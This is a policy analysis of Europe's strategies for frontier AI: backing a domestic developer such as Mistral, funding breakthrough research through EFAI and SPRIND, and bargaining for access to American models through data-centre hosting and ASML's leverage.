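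- Form a small coalition with countries such as Norway, the UK, Canada, Japan and South Korea, which also control parts of the AI supply chain.
- Make it easier for companies to reorganise around AI, while paying for retraining and income support, as Denmark does.
- Build on Europe's strengths in robotics and industrial AI, and screen foreign takeovers of manufacturers.
- Offer voters a positive picture of life with AI, since fear of decline will not persuade them to accept years of disruption.

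The target is for European data centres to have 15 per cent of the world's AI compute by 2031. Chip factories are already producing as much as they can, so Europe could reach this target only by attracting chips that would otherwise go elsewhere. Europe 2031 expects about nine of the ten percentage points Europe would gain to come from the American share.

Schaefer found critics with two different objections. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, said that for safety reasons Europe should not copy the American pursuit of huge autonomous models. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe argued that spending public money on data centres with American partners would create a false sense of security. Juijn replied that few European companies can build at this scale, and that in the worst case Europe could cut the power to an American data centre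 only if the centre were in Europe.

People who still want a European developer can point out that France invests in Helios more than two years after the point when, according to the story, Europe could still have changed course. The failure of a late, underfunded developer is weak evidence that an early, well-funded one would fail. But it does suggest that Europe may already be running out of time to build one.

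### Mistral as the test case

Mistral is the closest real counterpart to Helios. RTVE's *Europa reivindica su papel en la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron called it one of the few companies outside the United States and China that can develop frontier models. Its recent history gives some support to both optimists and pessimists.

In June 2026 Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues wrote that Mistral was falling further behind, and mentioned a rumour that SpaceX might buy it. In September Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, nearly double that of a year earlier. South Korea's Samsung Electronics led the investment, and the Scaleup Europe Fund was one of the co-leaders. The Commission set up the fund with roughly €5 billion so that large technology companies would not have to raise money abroad (Stanciuc, *Mistral raises €3bn at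 a €21bn valuation*, 2026). European public money is therefore already backing a European champion, alongside private investors.

ASML is Mistral's largest shareholder. It invested €1.3 billion in 2025 and another €400 million in September 2026 to keep its stake at about 11 per cent, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). Other investors include Nvidia and the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, so Mistral is European in its location and management but only partly in its ownership.

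Mistral said the September deal was the largest sale of shares to investors by any European technology company, but its American rivals have raised far more. By June 2026 Mistral had raised about $4 billion, OpenAI $186 billion and Anthropic $161 billion, according to PitchBook figures in ServerNews' *Mistral привлёк €3 млрд с оценкой рыночной стоимости более €21 млрд*. The new €3 billion is about a tenth of what Juijn, Pataki and colleagues thought in 2024 that a serious public effort would need.

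Mistral's revenue is growing fast from a low base. The company expects its annual recurring revenue to pass $1 billion this year, whereas Negele and colleagues reported an expected $60 million for 2025. The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, but the growth is clearly large. In June, Anthropic was on course to reach revenue of about $100 billion a year by December.

Mistral rents much of its compute and plans a data centre in Sweden. Mensch told reporters that Mistral wants to rely entirely on its own capacity in the long run, and then that the compute it owns would grow "around 100% in the next five years". He probably meant that Mistral would come to own nearly all the compute it uses. Taken literally, the quote means that the compute it owns would double in five years, while the world's AI capacity now doubles in about one.

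There is little new evidence on whether Mistral has narrowed its 2025 lag of 6 to 12 months. Mensch said that its next models would be "very competitive", but Mistral's funding announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, contained no test results. It argued that customers now care less about who has the most powerful model than about using AI without giving up control. A company that trails the frontier has an obvious interest in saying this, although more than 125 large companies, including Airbus and HSBC, use Mistral's products.

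Mistral's record suggests that Europe can sustain a developer that trails the frontier, but it does not yet show that private investors will fund a leading one.

### The pledge in Paris

European industry may supply some of the funding that the investors have not. On 2 December 2026 Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, hosted the Tech Creators Summit at the Élysée Palace. Eight companies (Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens) pledged to work together on AI. Together they spend almost €40 billion a year on research and development, according to Antena 3's *Emmanuel Macron anunţă o alianţă a opt giganţi industriali europeni*. That is more than the CERN for AI would have cost over three years, but presumably nearly all of it goes on existing products such as aircraft, cars and telephone networks.

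ASML and Mistral's plan to build large-scale European computing capacity is the project that matters most for a frontier developer. According to Libnanews' *IA industrielle*, the capacity would be used to train and run AI models and to serve companies and public bodies. Several of the companies also want an industry-funded centre for designing chips for cars, aircraft and robots, with the first designs due by 2028. This could eventually reduce Europe's dependence on American chip designers, but car chips are very different from those used to train frontier models.

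Macron said that neither the timelines nor the budgets were settled, according to UNN's *Europe no longer wants to depend on the US and China* (2026). The Élysée published an estimate that the eight projects could add up to €150 billion a year to Europe's GDP by 2030–2035, but did not explain the calculation, as InfoCom's *Κοινή διακήρυξη οκτώ ευρωπαϊκών εταιρειών για τη βιομηχανική AI* (2026) pointed out. Another 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth a little over €3 billion in total, Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported.

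Not everyone at the summit wanted to build at the frontier. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said that Europe should stop lamenting its position in AI and look to the next frontier, which he expected to be largely industry's use of the technology. The companies asked for lighter regulation but not for subsidies. For now the pledge is a statement of intent by possible customers and investors, and its value depends on how much compute they agree to buy.

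### Whether a public project could work

CERN is an odd model for a commercial race. It employs about 70 per cent of the world's leading particle physicists, partly because nobody else has such a large accelerator. But leading AI researchers can choose between several rich companies, some of which offer millions of dollars in shares. The Centre for Future Generations accepts much of this criticism. Its proposal rejects CERN's legal form, because an intergovernmental organisation takes too long to set up, and borrows its management methods from ARPA.

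Hiring would still be difficult. EuroHPC started quickly, but by the end of 2023 it had recruited only 21 additional staff, for a total of 36, and had missed its target. The think tank blames EuroHPC's self-imposed hiring restrictions and says a new body could avoid them. That is legally true, but governments would have to defend average staff costs of €500,000 a year to voters. The timetable is also a problem, because a five-year programme that began in 2027 would end in 2032, by which time many forecasters expect AGI to exist.

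The worry that 27 governments would dilute the project is well supported. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues describe a plan in which 16 countries were to train models in their own languages with less than €100 million between them. They also calculate that the EU's spending limit for a single "AI factory", a smaller public computing centre, would cover only about 5,000 superchips. They propose concentrating the chips on one to five campuses and most of the researchers in one place. They would offer the other countries a share of the outside research programmes, hoping they will accept not hosting the main site. This is a sensible bargain, but governments could still press for the money to be spread. A smaller group of willing countries could move faster, though it would have less to spend.

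A state-backed developer could also waste a lot of money. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues reply that a small effort is riskier, because customers flock to the best models and a mediocre one may earn almost nothing. Their graph of this uses invented numbers, so it illustrates the argument but isn't evidence for it. They add that Europe could rent out the chips if the project failed. That would limit the loss while compute is scarce, but chips lose value quickly, and the roughly €6 billion spent on salaries and energy would be lost. Investing public money alongside private investors, as the Scaleup Europe Fund did with Mistral, gives some protection against backing a hopeless company. It also tends to produce a company of the size private investors will support.

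Governments might still want a champion that loses money, as insurance. In *Europe 2031*, France's stake in Helios looks like a terrible investment until Washington rations American AI and demand for Helios's models soars. But Helios has too few chips to serve its new customers, and the gigafactories will not open for another year.

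## The case for seeking a breakthrough through new research ideas

Large American technology companies plan to spend more than $600 billion on data centres in 2026, about 20 times the public and private money that the EU hopes to raise for all its gigafactories, according to The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories*. Europe cannot outspend these companies, so some Europeans want to look for a new architecture (a model's basic design) or a training method that needs far less compute.

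The German government's innovation agency, SPRIND, has made seeking a breakthrough through new research ideas its official strategy. Jano Costard, who runs its competitions, said that Europe cannot compete with today's Anthropic and has to create new paradigms, according to Večernji list's *Europa više ne želi ovisiti o Americi*. Von der Leyen made a milder version of the argument in February 2025, saying that AI developers should compete on innovation and not just on chips or money, Science|Business reported.

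A more efficient method could make up for much of Europe's shortage of compute. The EU has about one fifteenth of the compute of the United States. If a European developer had the same fraction of an American rival's compute and found a method ten times as efficient, its effective compute would rise from 7 to 67 per cent of the rival's. But the rival could adopt the method too, which would return the European developer to 7 per cent.

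The head start would also be short. On the trends Negele and colleagues report, a leading developer's effective compute grows about 14-fold a year, so a tenfold improvement equals roughly ten months of progress.

### The European Future AI Initiative

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris on 2 December 2026. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes it as a way to pool public compute and private investment in a new laboratory. Libnanews reported that the laboratory will be a non-profit and will do research too expensive for a university team and too far from the market for most investors.

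The founders put the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion, but much of that is not cash. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* reports that AMD, an American chip designer, and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of the German group that owns Lidl, have promised more than €800 million over five years. This will be a mix of money, computing time and engineering help, which the launch announcement did not break down. AMD has a commercial reason to take part. *AMD Wins Massive $450M Contract To Power Europe's LUMI-AI Computer* (Lilly, 2026) reports that the company's chips will power LUMI-AI, a public supercomputer due in Finland in late 2027. If European researchers design new methods on AMD's hardware, its larger rival Nvidia may lose some of its hold on the market.

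The seven governments are also studying whether to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by a GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI computation. The annual amount would equal about 11,400 GPUs running all year, roughly a ninth of the 100,000 chips planned for one gigafactory.

It would still be generous by the standards of European public research. In an earlier EU competition, four start-ups shared 8 million GPU-hours and €1 million, according to LUMI, one of the supercomputers that supplied the time. But it is very little compared with what the leading companies have. Colossus 2 has about 130 times as much computing power as EFAI would have if its chips were as fast as Nvidia's H100s. The governments have also not said which machines they would use or where. This matters because a team could train a large model on 11,400 chips in one building,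 but not on the same number scattered over seven countries.

To pool computing time, the governments are preparing a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal form that lets EU countries run a digital project together. The consortium will own the laboratory, which will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the compute among them. An advisory committee that includes Bernhard Schölkopf, a director in Germany's Max Planck network, will help find a leader and set the first research topics. These will probably include models of the physical world, learning methods, simulation and tools for scientific discovery. The laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

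*Frontier AI initiative*, the Centre for Future Generations' analysis of the delayed Franco-German project EFAI, argues for making the project a non-profit because AI companies under pressure to release products have less incentive to explore unfamiliar methods. It adds that private capital should take over once a project succeeds. It also reports that the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5-fold a year, and that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train one. EFAI's private partners have promised about €160 million a year, which might pay for a discovery, but turning it into a frontier model would require other funding.

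### The two public competitions

The terms of the Commission's Frontier AI Grand Challenge favour a conventional large model over a search for a breakthrough. Entrants had to propose a model with at least 400 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The single winner receives up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's supercomputing capacity for one year, and the model must be open, according to the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026). Only industrial companies established in the EU and under EU control could enter, with or without research partners, according to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*.

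In June 2026 the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open model in all 24 official EU languages (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The prize is a year of computing, so the results will probably not be known before mid-2027.

The Commission's minimum model size is an odd requirement for anyone who hopes that better methods will make size less important. It was also easy to meet, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released an open model with 671 billion parameters in December 2024. That model already used the design the Commission recommended, a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. A good open model in Maltese or Estonian would be useful to speakers of those languages, but it would do little to test the case for new ideas.

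SPRIND's €125 million Next Frontier AI Challenge is a much better test. To qualify, a team had to present an approach that promised at least a tenfold improvement in something important, such as the amount of data or energy that a system needs or its ability to keep learning. SPRIND told applicants to leapfrog OpenAI rather than catch up with it, according to The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition*. The competition has three stages, and SPRIND (2026) set out the grants for each:

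| Stage | Teams | Grant per team | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 to February 2027 | 10 | up to €3 million | €30 million |
| Second stage | up to 6 | €8 million | €48 million |
| Final stage, to autumn 2028 | up to 3 | €15.5 million | €46.5 million |

A team that reaches the end receives €26.5 million, and SPRIND takes no shares in return. SPRIND will then help each of the three winners raise €1 billion from public and private investors. That sum is a target rather than a commitment, and almost 40 times what each winner will have received by then. The deadline for raising the money has moved slightly since April, when a news agency report in Rhein-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) gave it as the end of June 2028.

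The ten teams were selected from applicants in more than 30 countries. Six are in Germany, France and Italy, and the other four are in the UK and Switzerland, outside the EU. Several work on robots, and others work on automating scientific research or on systems that learn continuously from new experience. One team is training a model on the parameters of other neural networks, hoping to make language models much more efficient. This is presumably Weight Space Labs, judging by its name in SPRIND's *Ten teams selected for Next Frontier AI* (2026).

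In the first stage, teams must provide technical proof that their concept works (Tech.eu, *SPRIND launches €125M Next Frontier AI challenge to back new AI paradigms*, 2026). This stage was under way by September (SPRIND, *Next Frontier AI*, 2026), and the first public sign of progress should be the jury's choice of teams in February 2027. At $2 per chip-hour, €3 million would rent about 340 chips for the seven months, with nothing left for salaries. The teams can therefore test their ideas on small models but not at frontier scale.

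### Private bets on world models

Private investors have put far more money into unconventional AI in Europe than governments have. In the months before July 2026, AMI Labs in Paris raised over $1 billion, while Ineffable Intelligence and Recursive Superintelligence, both in London, raised $1.1 billion and $650 million. Together they raised about 19 times the funding for SPRIND's competition, though the two London companies are outside the EU.

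AMI Labs works on world models, which learn to predict how a physical scene will change, for instance after a robot moves its arm. A robot can use such a model to compare several actions before it tries one. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs after leaving Meta, has long argued that language models, which learn to predict the next word in a text, will not reach human-level intelligence because text contains too little information about the physical world. If he is right, American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the wrong technology, and Europe's disadvantage in that technology matters less.

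*V-JEPA 2* (Assran and colleagues, 2025), which Meta published while LeCun was still there, demonstrated the approach. The researchers trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each video and having the model predict what was missing. It predicted a compressed description of the hidden part rather than every pixel, so it did not have to predict details such as the exact movement of leaves. They then trained it further on 62 hours of robot recordings. The resulting system could control robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data, and it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts.

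Sixty-two hours is very little robot data, which should encourage small laboratories. But the initial training needed an enormous collection of video and the chips to process it. World models may need as much compute as language models, or more. Google DeepMind and Nvidia are also developing them, so Europe faces competition.

LeCun's criticism of language models also looks weaker than it did in 2025, because models built largely on that technology have since solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics. That does not settle the argument about robots, since a computer can check a proof far more easily than a robot can learn to clear a table. Robotics may also suit Europe better. Costard sees industrial data and manufacturing expertise as possible European advantages, according to Calea Europeană's *Germania lansează o competiție de 125 milioane de euro*.

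### Whether ideas can replace compute

Better methods have contributed a great deal to AI progress, though less than growth in compute. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted equations to over 200 language model test results from 2012 to 2023 to separate the effect of new methods from the effect of scale. They estimated that better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months, which matches the rate Negele and colleagues report. They attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in performance to growing compute and the rest to better methods.

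Later work suggests that many of the gains from better methods depended on scale. The earlier estimates imply that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce this gain by removing important innovations from small models one at a time. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others in the literature accounted for less than another tenfold.

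Most of the unexplained gain came from the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and an older architecture, the LSTM, at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. As an invented example, such a method might be three times as efficient in a small experiment and a hundred times as efficient in a huge training run. When they allowed for this effect, they could explain a gain of almost 7,000-fold.

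The most valuable kind of idea helps the developers with the most compute more than anyone else, which is a problem for the breakthrough strategy. A poorly funded laboratory might also abandon such an idea because its small experiments would show only a modest improvement.

Finding a new idea can take little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used to train two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek V3, and estimates the compute used to develop each one. Researchers could have developed about half of them on hardware no more powerful than eight H100 chips, which SPRIND's teams can afford. The transformer's inventors at Google used a single machine with eight older chips, and their longest training run took three and a half days.

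Barnett's count calls for some caution because it gives minor adjustments the same weight as fundamental ones and leaves out the compute spent on ideas that failed. Among the innovations that needed substantial compute, the requirement doubled each year. So people may have already found the half of ideas that need little compute.

Good ideas also spread fast. Google published the transformer in 2017, and a year later OpenAI used it in its first GPT model. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept the method secret. Four months later DeepSeek released a comparable model and published its method. Europe has lost out this way before. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM in 1997 while working in Munich and Lugano, and by 2016 Google was using it in its translation service.

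Pilz, Heim and Brown's *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes how better methods let more people reach a given level of capability, but also let those with the most compute go further. A European discovery would therefore let Europe do more with the chips it has, but would not necessarily bring it closer to the frontier.

### DeepSeek as a precedent

Supporters of the strategy often point to DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American export rules. The final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, which DeepSeek estimated would cost about $5.6 million to rent. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek's models surprised American investors that month, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day.

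As DeepSeek said, the $5.6 million excluded staff, earlier experiments and the cost of buying the chips. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind the company, had acquired about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before American export controls began in 2022. DeepSeek therefore had patient funding and plenty of hardware for experiments, and did not need to persuade outside investors. EFAI could offer European researchers something similar. Its 100 million GPU-hours a year would cover about 36 training runs the size of V3's.

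Events since DeepSeek's success suggest that compute still matters. The four largest American cloud companies did not cut their spending, which is on course to rise by about three quarters in 2026. DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, but the most capable models are still American. Clever engineering let DeepSeek follow the leaders closely without overtaking them. Following that closely would still be an improvement for Europe, whose best developer was 6 to 12 months behind in 2025.

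DeepSeek's efficiency also came mostly from many refinements to existing language models, an approach Costard considers wrong for Europe. It is good evidence that a company with fewer chips can use them better, but much weaker evidence that such a company can invent a replacement for language models.

### Research done by AI

The strategy depends on Europe having researchers with good ideas, but AI may soon make good ideas much less scarce. If AI systems can propose thousands of new architectures, a company's progress will depend more on how many it can test. Automated researchers and their experiments both need compute, so the companies that already have the most chips would have an advantage in both generating ideas and testing them.

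The strength of this advantage depends on whether a laboratory can replace large experiments with more thinking. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied this question using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one of their models, research labour and compute were substitutes, so a laboratory with clever enough researchers could manage with fewer chips. In another, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, they were complements, and extra researchers achieved little without extra chips. Ten years of data on four companies are not enough to choose between the two models.

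Automated research could also help small European laboratories, which currently find it hard to hire experienced staff, because a team of ten with access to a strong model might do the work of a hundred. But they would have to buy that access from the companies they are trying to overtake, and a supplier could keep its best research model for itself. Outsiders may be able to compete for longer on an unusual approach such as world models, because the leading companies will probably use most of their automated researchers to improve the products they already sell. If a European team published a promising result, though, those companies could redirect their automated researchers to it within days.

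### What would have to follow a discovery

A European laboratory that found a much better method would have to keep it secret or exploit it before others could. EFAI's founders have promised open science and hope to create companies, but they have not decided how the laboratory will license its results. The Centre for Future Generations wants strong protection against espionage and theft. Both aims are reasonable, since openness attracts academics and secrecy protects the investment. But a laboratory that immediately published a discovery as important as the transformer would give it to companies with a hundred times its compute. It could delay publication until it had trained a large model itself, but researchers change jobs and talk to one another, and judging by o1, secrecy may protect its lead for only a few months.

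A few months is not long enough to build a data centre, so the compute would have to exist already. Construction of the gigafactories has not begun, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, partly because few European companies want to rent chips for training. A breakthrough would create that demand suddenly, at a time nobody can predict. Governments could prepare by reserving the right to take over a large block of public or commercial capacity at short notice. They would pay for the reservation even if no breakthrough came, but it would cost much less than building a site for one laboratory. Without such a reservation, the discoverers would probably rent from an American cloud company that was also a competitor.

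They would also need investors who let the company stay European. SPRIND's grants leave ownership with the founders, and Johannes Otterbach, who helped start the competition, wants 30 companies on the scale of AMI Labs, with Europeans holding most of the shares. At €1 billion each, that would cost as much as the whole gigafactory programme. The Commission is preparing a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund that could invest in AI companies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). Without such investors, a company can end up under foreign ownership, as DeepMind did in 2014. It was a small London company with unusual ideas about reinforcement learning when Google bought it, and Google could offer it far more money and computing power than it had on its own. European shareholders could refuse an offer like that, but they would then have to pay for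 the chips themselves.

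## The case for securing access to foreign frontier AI

A hospital that uses AI to read scans needs to know that the best model will still be available next year, but it has little reason to care who trained it. Some Europeans conclude that Europe should bargain for foreign frontier AI instead of building its own. They want guaranteed access, meaning a right and ability to use these systems that neither the supplier nor its government can easily withdraw. Bargaining should cost far less than building and could bring results sooner, because the models already exist.

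### The strategy of September 2026

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (Schnitzer, Privitera and colleagues, 2026) makes this case most fully. Monika Schnitzer, who chairs Germany's council of economic experts, convened the group, and Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank, led the editing. Contributors include the economists Philippe Aghion and Daron Acemoglu, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former commissioner Margrethe Vestager and the former Irish prime minister Leo Varadkar. The project took no money or instructions from companies, governments or EU institutions, and contributors did not have to agree with everything in the paper. Michiel Bakker worked on this paper as well as the study by Negele and colleagues and Europe 2031's forecast, so the similarity of the three documents is weaker evidence than it may seem.

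Nič (2026), in *Evropa a špičková AI*, lists four claims behind the strategy, which the group itself calls contestable:

- Transformative AI could arrive within a few years.
- Access to the best models will then be essential to prosperity and sovereignty.
- Europe has not reliably secured that access.
- Europe will therefore depend on the decisions of foreign governments and companies.

Europe's access looks insecure because the US government temporarily cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models in June 2026. The timing of transformative AI is much less certain. The group replies to doubters that once such AI arrives, it will be too late to start preparing. Many of its recommendations, such as faster permits and better protection against cyberattacks, would be useful anyway. This argument is weaker for public spending on data centres, which could lose much of their value if demand for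 AI is lower than expected.

The group prefers securing access to foreign AI over building a domestic alternative, mainly because of cost. Nič reports the group's estimate that a serious attempt to catch up would take about €800 billion in the first three years. That is about 25 times what Juijn, Pataki and colleagues thought a CERN for AI would cost, although they did not plan to compete with American companies on the same methods. The group thinks a half-hearted attempt would probably be the worst option. Customers do favour the best models, spending about a hundred times as much on American frontier models as on those of a European "fast follower".

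The most expensive of the strategy's more than 40 recommendations is that Europe should commit €100 billion and attract €1.5 trillion from private investors to raise its share of the world's AI compute from 5 to 15 per cent by 2030, Tech.eu reported. According to Krone's *Experten-Papier*, Schnitzer said that Europe needs another 45 GW for data centres by then, at a cost of about €1.3 trillion, and that European companies cannot manage this alone. Forty-five gigawatts is more than 20 times Europe's present AI capacity. Tripling Europe's share requires such a large increase because the world total is growing very fast.

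The plan is therefore cheap for taxpayers, even though its total cost is about twice the €800 billion for a catch-up attempt. Private investors, many of them foreign, would pay more than 90 per cent of the plan's cost and bear most of the losses if demand for AI fell.

In return for hosting these data centres, European countries would ask for access to the models, which the group calls "compute for access". American and Chinese companies urgently need places where they can build and connect data centres quickly. A host country would offer a site, a fast permit and a grid connection. In exchange, the company would promise access on the same terms its customers at home get, including to restricted releases such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing. That project gave selected partners early use of a model with exceptional hacking ability in April 2026 so that they could prepare their defences. A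 company that broke its promise would lose its favourable electricity supply and, in the extreme case, its chips.

The group also wants an alliance of willing EU countries to use Europe's strengths in the AI supply chain, above all ASML's machines (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year*). It recommends bringing frontier AI expertise into EU institutions and adding AI threats to crisis plans. The strategy leaves out military AI and how to get businesses to use the technology. These are large omissions, because governments are especially likely to restrict AI with military uses, and access to AI is worth little to a company that does not use it.

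### The Commission's expert forum

The AI Office's Expert Forum on Frontier AI had reached similar conclusions two months earlier. Its members warned that the next one to two years could be decisive and, according to the European Commission, called weaker models an imperfect substitute for the frontier. This casts doubt on the hope that Europe could manage with Mistral or free open-weight models. A slightly weaker model may be good enough for translating documents, but a bank that uses one to look for security flaws may miss flaws that an attacker with a better model finds.

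The experts also warned against trying to make a European version of every technology. According to Agenda Digitale's *Intelligenza artificiale, la via per la sovranità secondo l'AI Office* (2026), they defined sovereignty as Europe's ability to access frontier models wherever they come from, choose between suppliers, control how the models operate in Europe through independent audits, and benefit from them economically. A country whose contract with one American company guaranteed access would not meet this definition, because it could not choose between suppliers.

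The experts differed over how far Europe should also try to build its own frontier AI. They thought a European frontier capability depends first on better conditions for private investors, and that compute and energy are the most urgent needs. Only some wanted to add selective support for risky projects, whether these used today's methods or new ones. Several saw the growing use of AI in AI research as a step towards systems that build their own successors, which would make catching up much harder.

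The forum met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants report what people said but not who said it, so there is no way to tell who held which view. Agenda Digitale reports that the participants included nine European developers, including Mistral, as well as large non-European ones. Mistral has an interest in Europe building its own frontier AI, while companies that already sell it have an interest in Europe buying theirs.

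### Ways to secure access

The simplest way to secure access is a contract in which an AI company promises a ministry or business a certain amount of use at an agreed price. This protects the customer if the company later raises its prices or serves others first. Good terms are hard to get, because the largest buyers have already booked much of the frontier capacity for years ahead, and smaller European customers have to take the market price, as the American think tank ICLE notes. Contracts also offer little protection against governments. An American company has to obey an American export order whatever it has promised its customers, and compensation paid afterwards would not help a power grid that lost access to AI during a cyberattack.

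Hosting the models in Europe gives the host government some physical control, since it could cut power to a data centre that cost its owner tens of billions of euros. Grimm adds in *Building liberal compute* that restrictions might become harder to impose once several companies have AI infrastructure in Europe. Shamir and Negele (2025) call this approach "strategic indispensability" in *RAND Europe's response to the EU Cloud and AI Development Act*. They recommended it more than a year before Schnitzer and her colleagues did, with the same target of 15 per cent by 2030.

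A company could remotely delete its model from a European site, leaving the host with chips but no frontier AI. The chips would still be valuable for running European or open-weight models, so hosting works better as a deterrent than as a way to keep a particular model. Hosting does not fully protect data either. The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data that American companies store in Europe, as the Centre for Future Generations points out, so the most sensitive uses may need European-owned machines.

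Companies may also refuse to put their best models in Europe if they fear that spies could steal them there. The Future Society, an AI policy think tank, notes that the governments that license these companies might object too. It adds that some kinds of leverage may require a country to host enough compute. Nobody seems to know how much is enough, but the Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI* (2025) proposes at least 10 per cent of the world total, and Dada's *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot* proposes 20 per cent within five years.

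EU institutions and governments could also buy access jointly, which the Commission has said it will explore, according to The Record. Joint buying would help small countries that have little to offer a supplier on their own, and would stop suppliers from playing governments off against one another. It would not create capacity that suppliers lack or refuse to sell. It might also do little for ordinary businesses, since the Commission's planned criteria for access to restricted models cover public authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, security companies and researchers.

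The Commission's negotiations this year were slow. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that by May, OpenAI had offered the Commission a cybersecurity model unprompted, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that the EU gained access to that model in September, after about three months. Britain's AI Security Institute was already testing Mythos in the spring. Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, so its skill in testing models probably mattered more than its bargaining power, though its close security ties with the United States may also have helped. This supports the recommendation to bring more technical experts into EU institutions.

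A treaty could directly address the risk of an official ban, which contracts leave open. The EU's revised deal with Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, lets the EU suspend trade benefits if a partner seriously violates its climate commitments, and the EU could seek a similar clause on AI from the United States. However, treaties usually contain exceptions for national security, and a government would probably restrict AI on those grounds. Alliances did not stop the Biden administration from setting limits on AI chips for 18 EU countries in an export framework that the US has since revoked.

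Dada wants "AI middle powers" to negotiate as a coalition. The Netherlands has ASML, South Korea makes the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, Japan makes a large share of the world's chipmaking equipment, and Canada, France and Norway have plenty of energy. Dada argues that any one of these advantages is fragile on its own because technical progress could make it redundant. A coalition would make it harder for the United States to single out one country. It could still fall apart if a member accepted a better offer for itself, and the temptation would be strong for Japan and South Korea, which rely on American troops for their defence.

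### What Europe can bargain with

Almost every advanced AI chip depends on ASML's extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, and competitors are unlikely to catch up soon. Each machine's laser alone has 457,329 parts, and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon failed to develop rival machines despite investing billions of dollars. Negele and colleagues report that Dutch export restrictions have significantly slowed China's progress in advanced chipmaking. But the Dutch government imposed those restrictions under American pressure, and so far the United States has used this leverage more than Europe has.

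The EU is also a market of roughly 450 million people and the largest trading partner of the United States. Some estimates suggest that a single training run could cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, and American companies would need foreign customers to recover that money. The EU has used access to its market as leverage before, for example when it made Switzerland accept the free movement of people in return for partial access. This leverage is weak while frontier AI is scarce, because companies that can sell all their capacity at home would lose little without European customers, as Schnitzer and her colleagues acknowledge. It would grow if supply caught up with demand.

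Regulation gives the EU influence because offering one version of a model worldwide costs companies less than making a separate version for Europe. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. But regulators can only set conditions for selling in Europe. The AI Office gained the power to fine AI developers in August 2026, but a fine cannot make a company offer its best model to Europeans, and banning a model would deny them access to it. Companies may also leave features out of their European products if the rules become too unpredictable.

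Dada counts Germany's industrial data as another asset, and factory records could be particularly useful for training robots. The data's value as leverage is largely untested. Most of it belongs to companies, many of which would happily share it with an American supplier for a better product. Europe also cannot take data back once a supplier has copied it, so it could use data to obtain an agreement but not to enforce one.

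### If Europe withheld ASML's machines

If the United States cut Europe off from frontier AI, Europe could respond through ASML. The Dutch government would decide, not Brussels, because export controls are mainly a national power. It could refuse export licences for new machines, and it could stop ASML's engineers from servicing machines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes roughly 90 per cent of the world's most advanced processors. Ending maintenance would hurt sooner than refusing new machines, since TSMC could keep using the ones it has. Both measures would harm Taiwan, which would not be responsible for the cutoff, and would reduce the supply of chips to European data centres.

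The United States could then retaliate against ASML. The company depends on Cymer, its American laser division, so Washington could stop it from building machines for anyone by blocking shipments of essential parts. Washington also claims authority under its Foreign Direct Product Rule over many foreign products made with American technology. Negele and colleagues warn that delaying equipment or denying maintenance could violate that rule and escalate the dispute.

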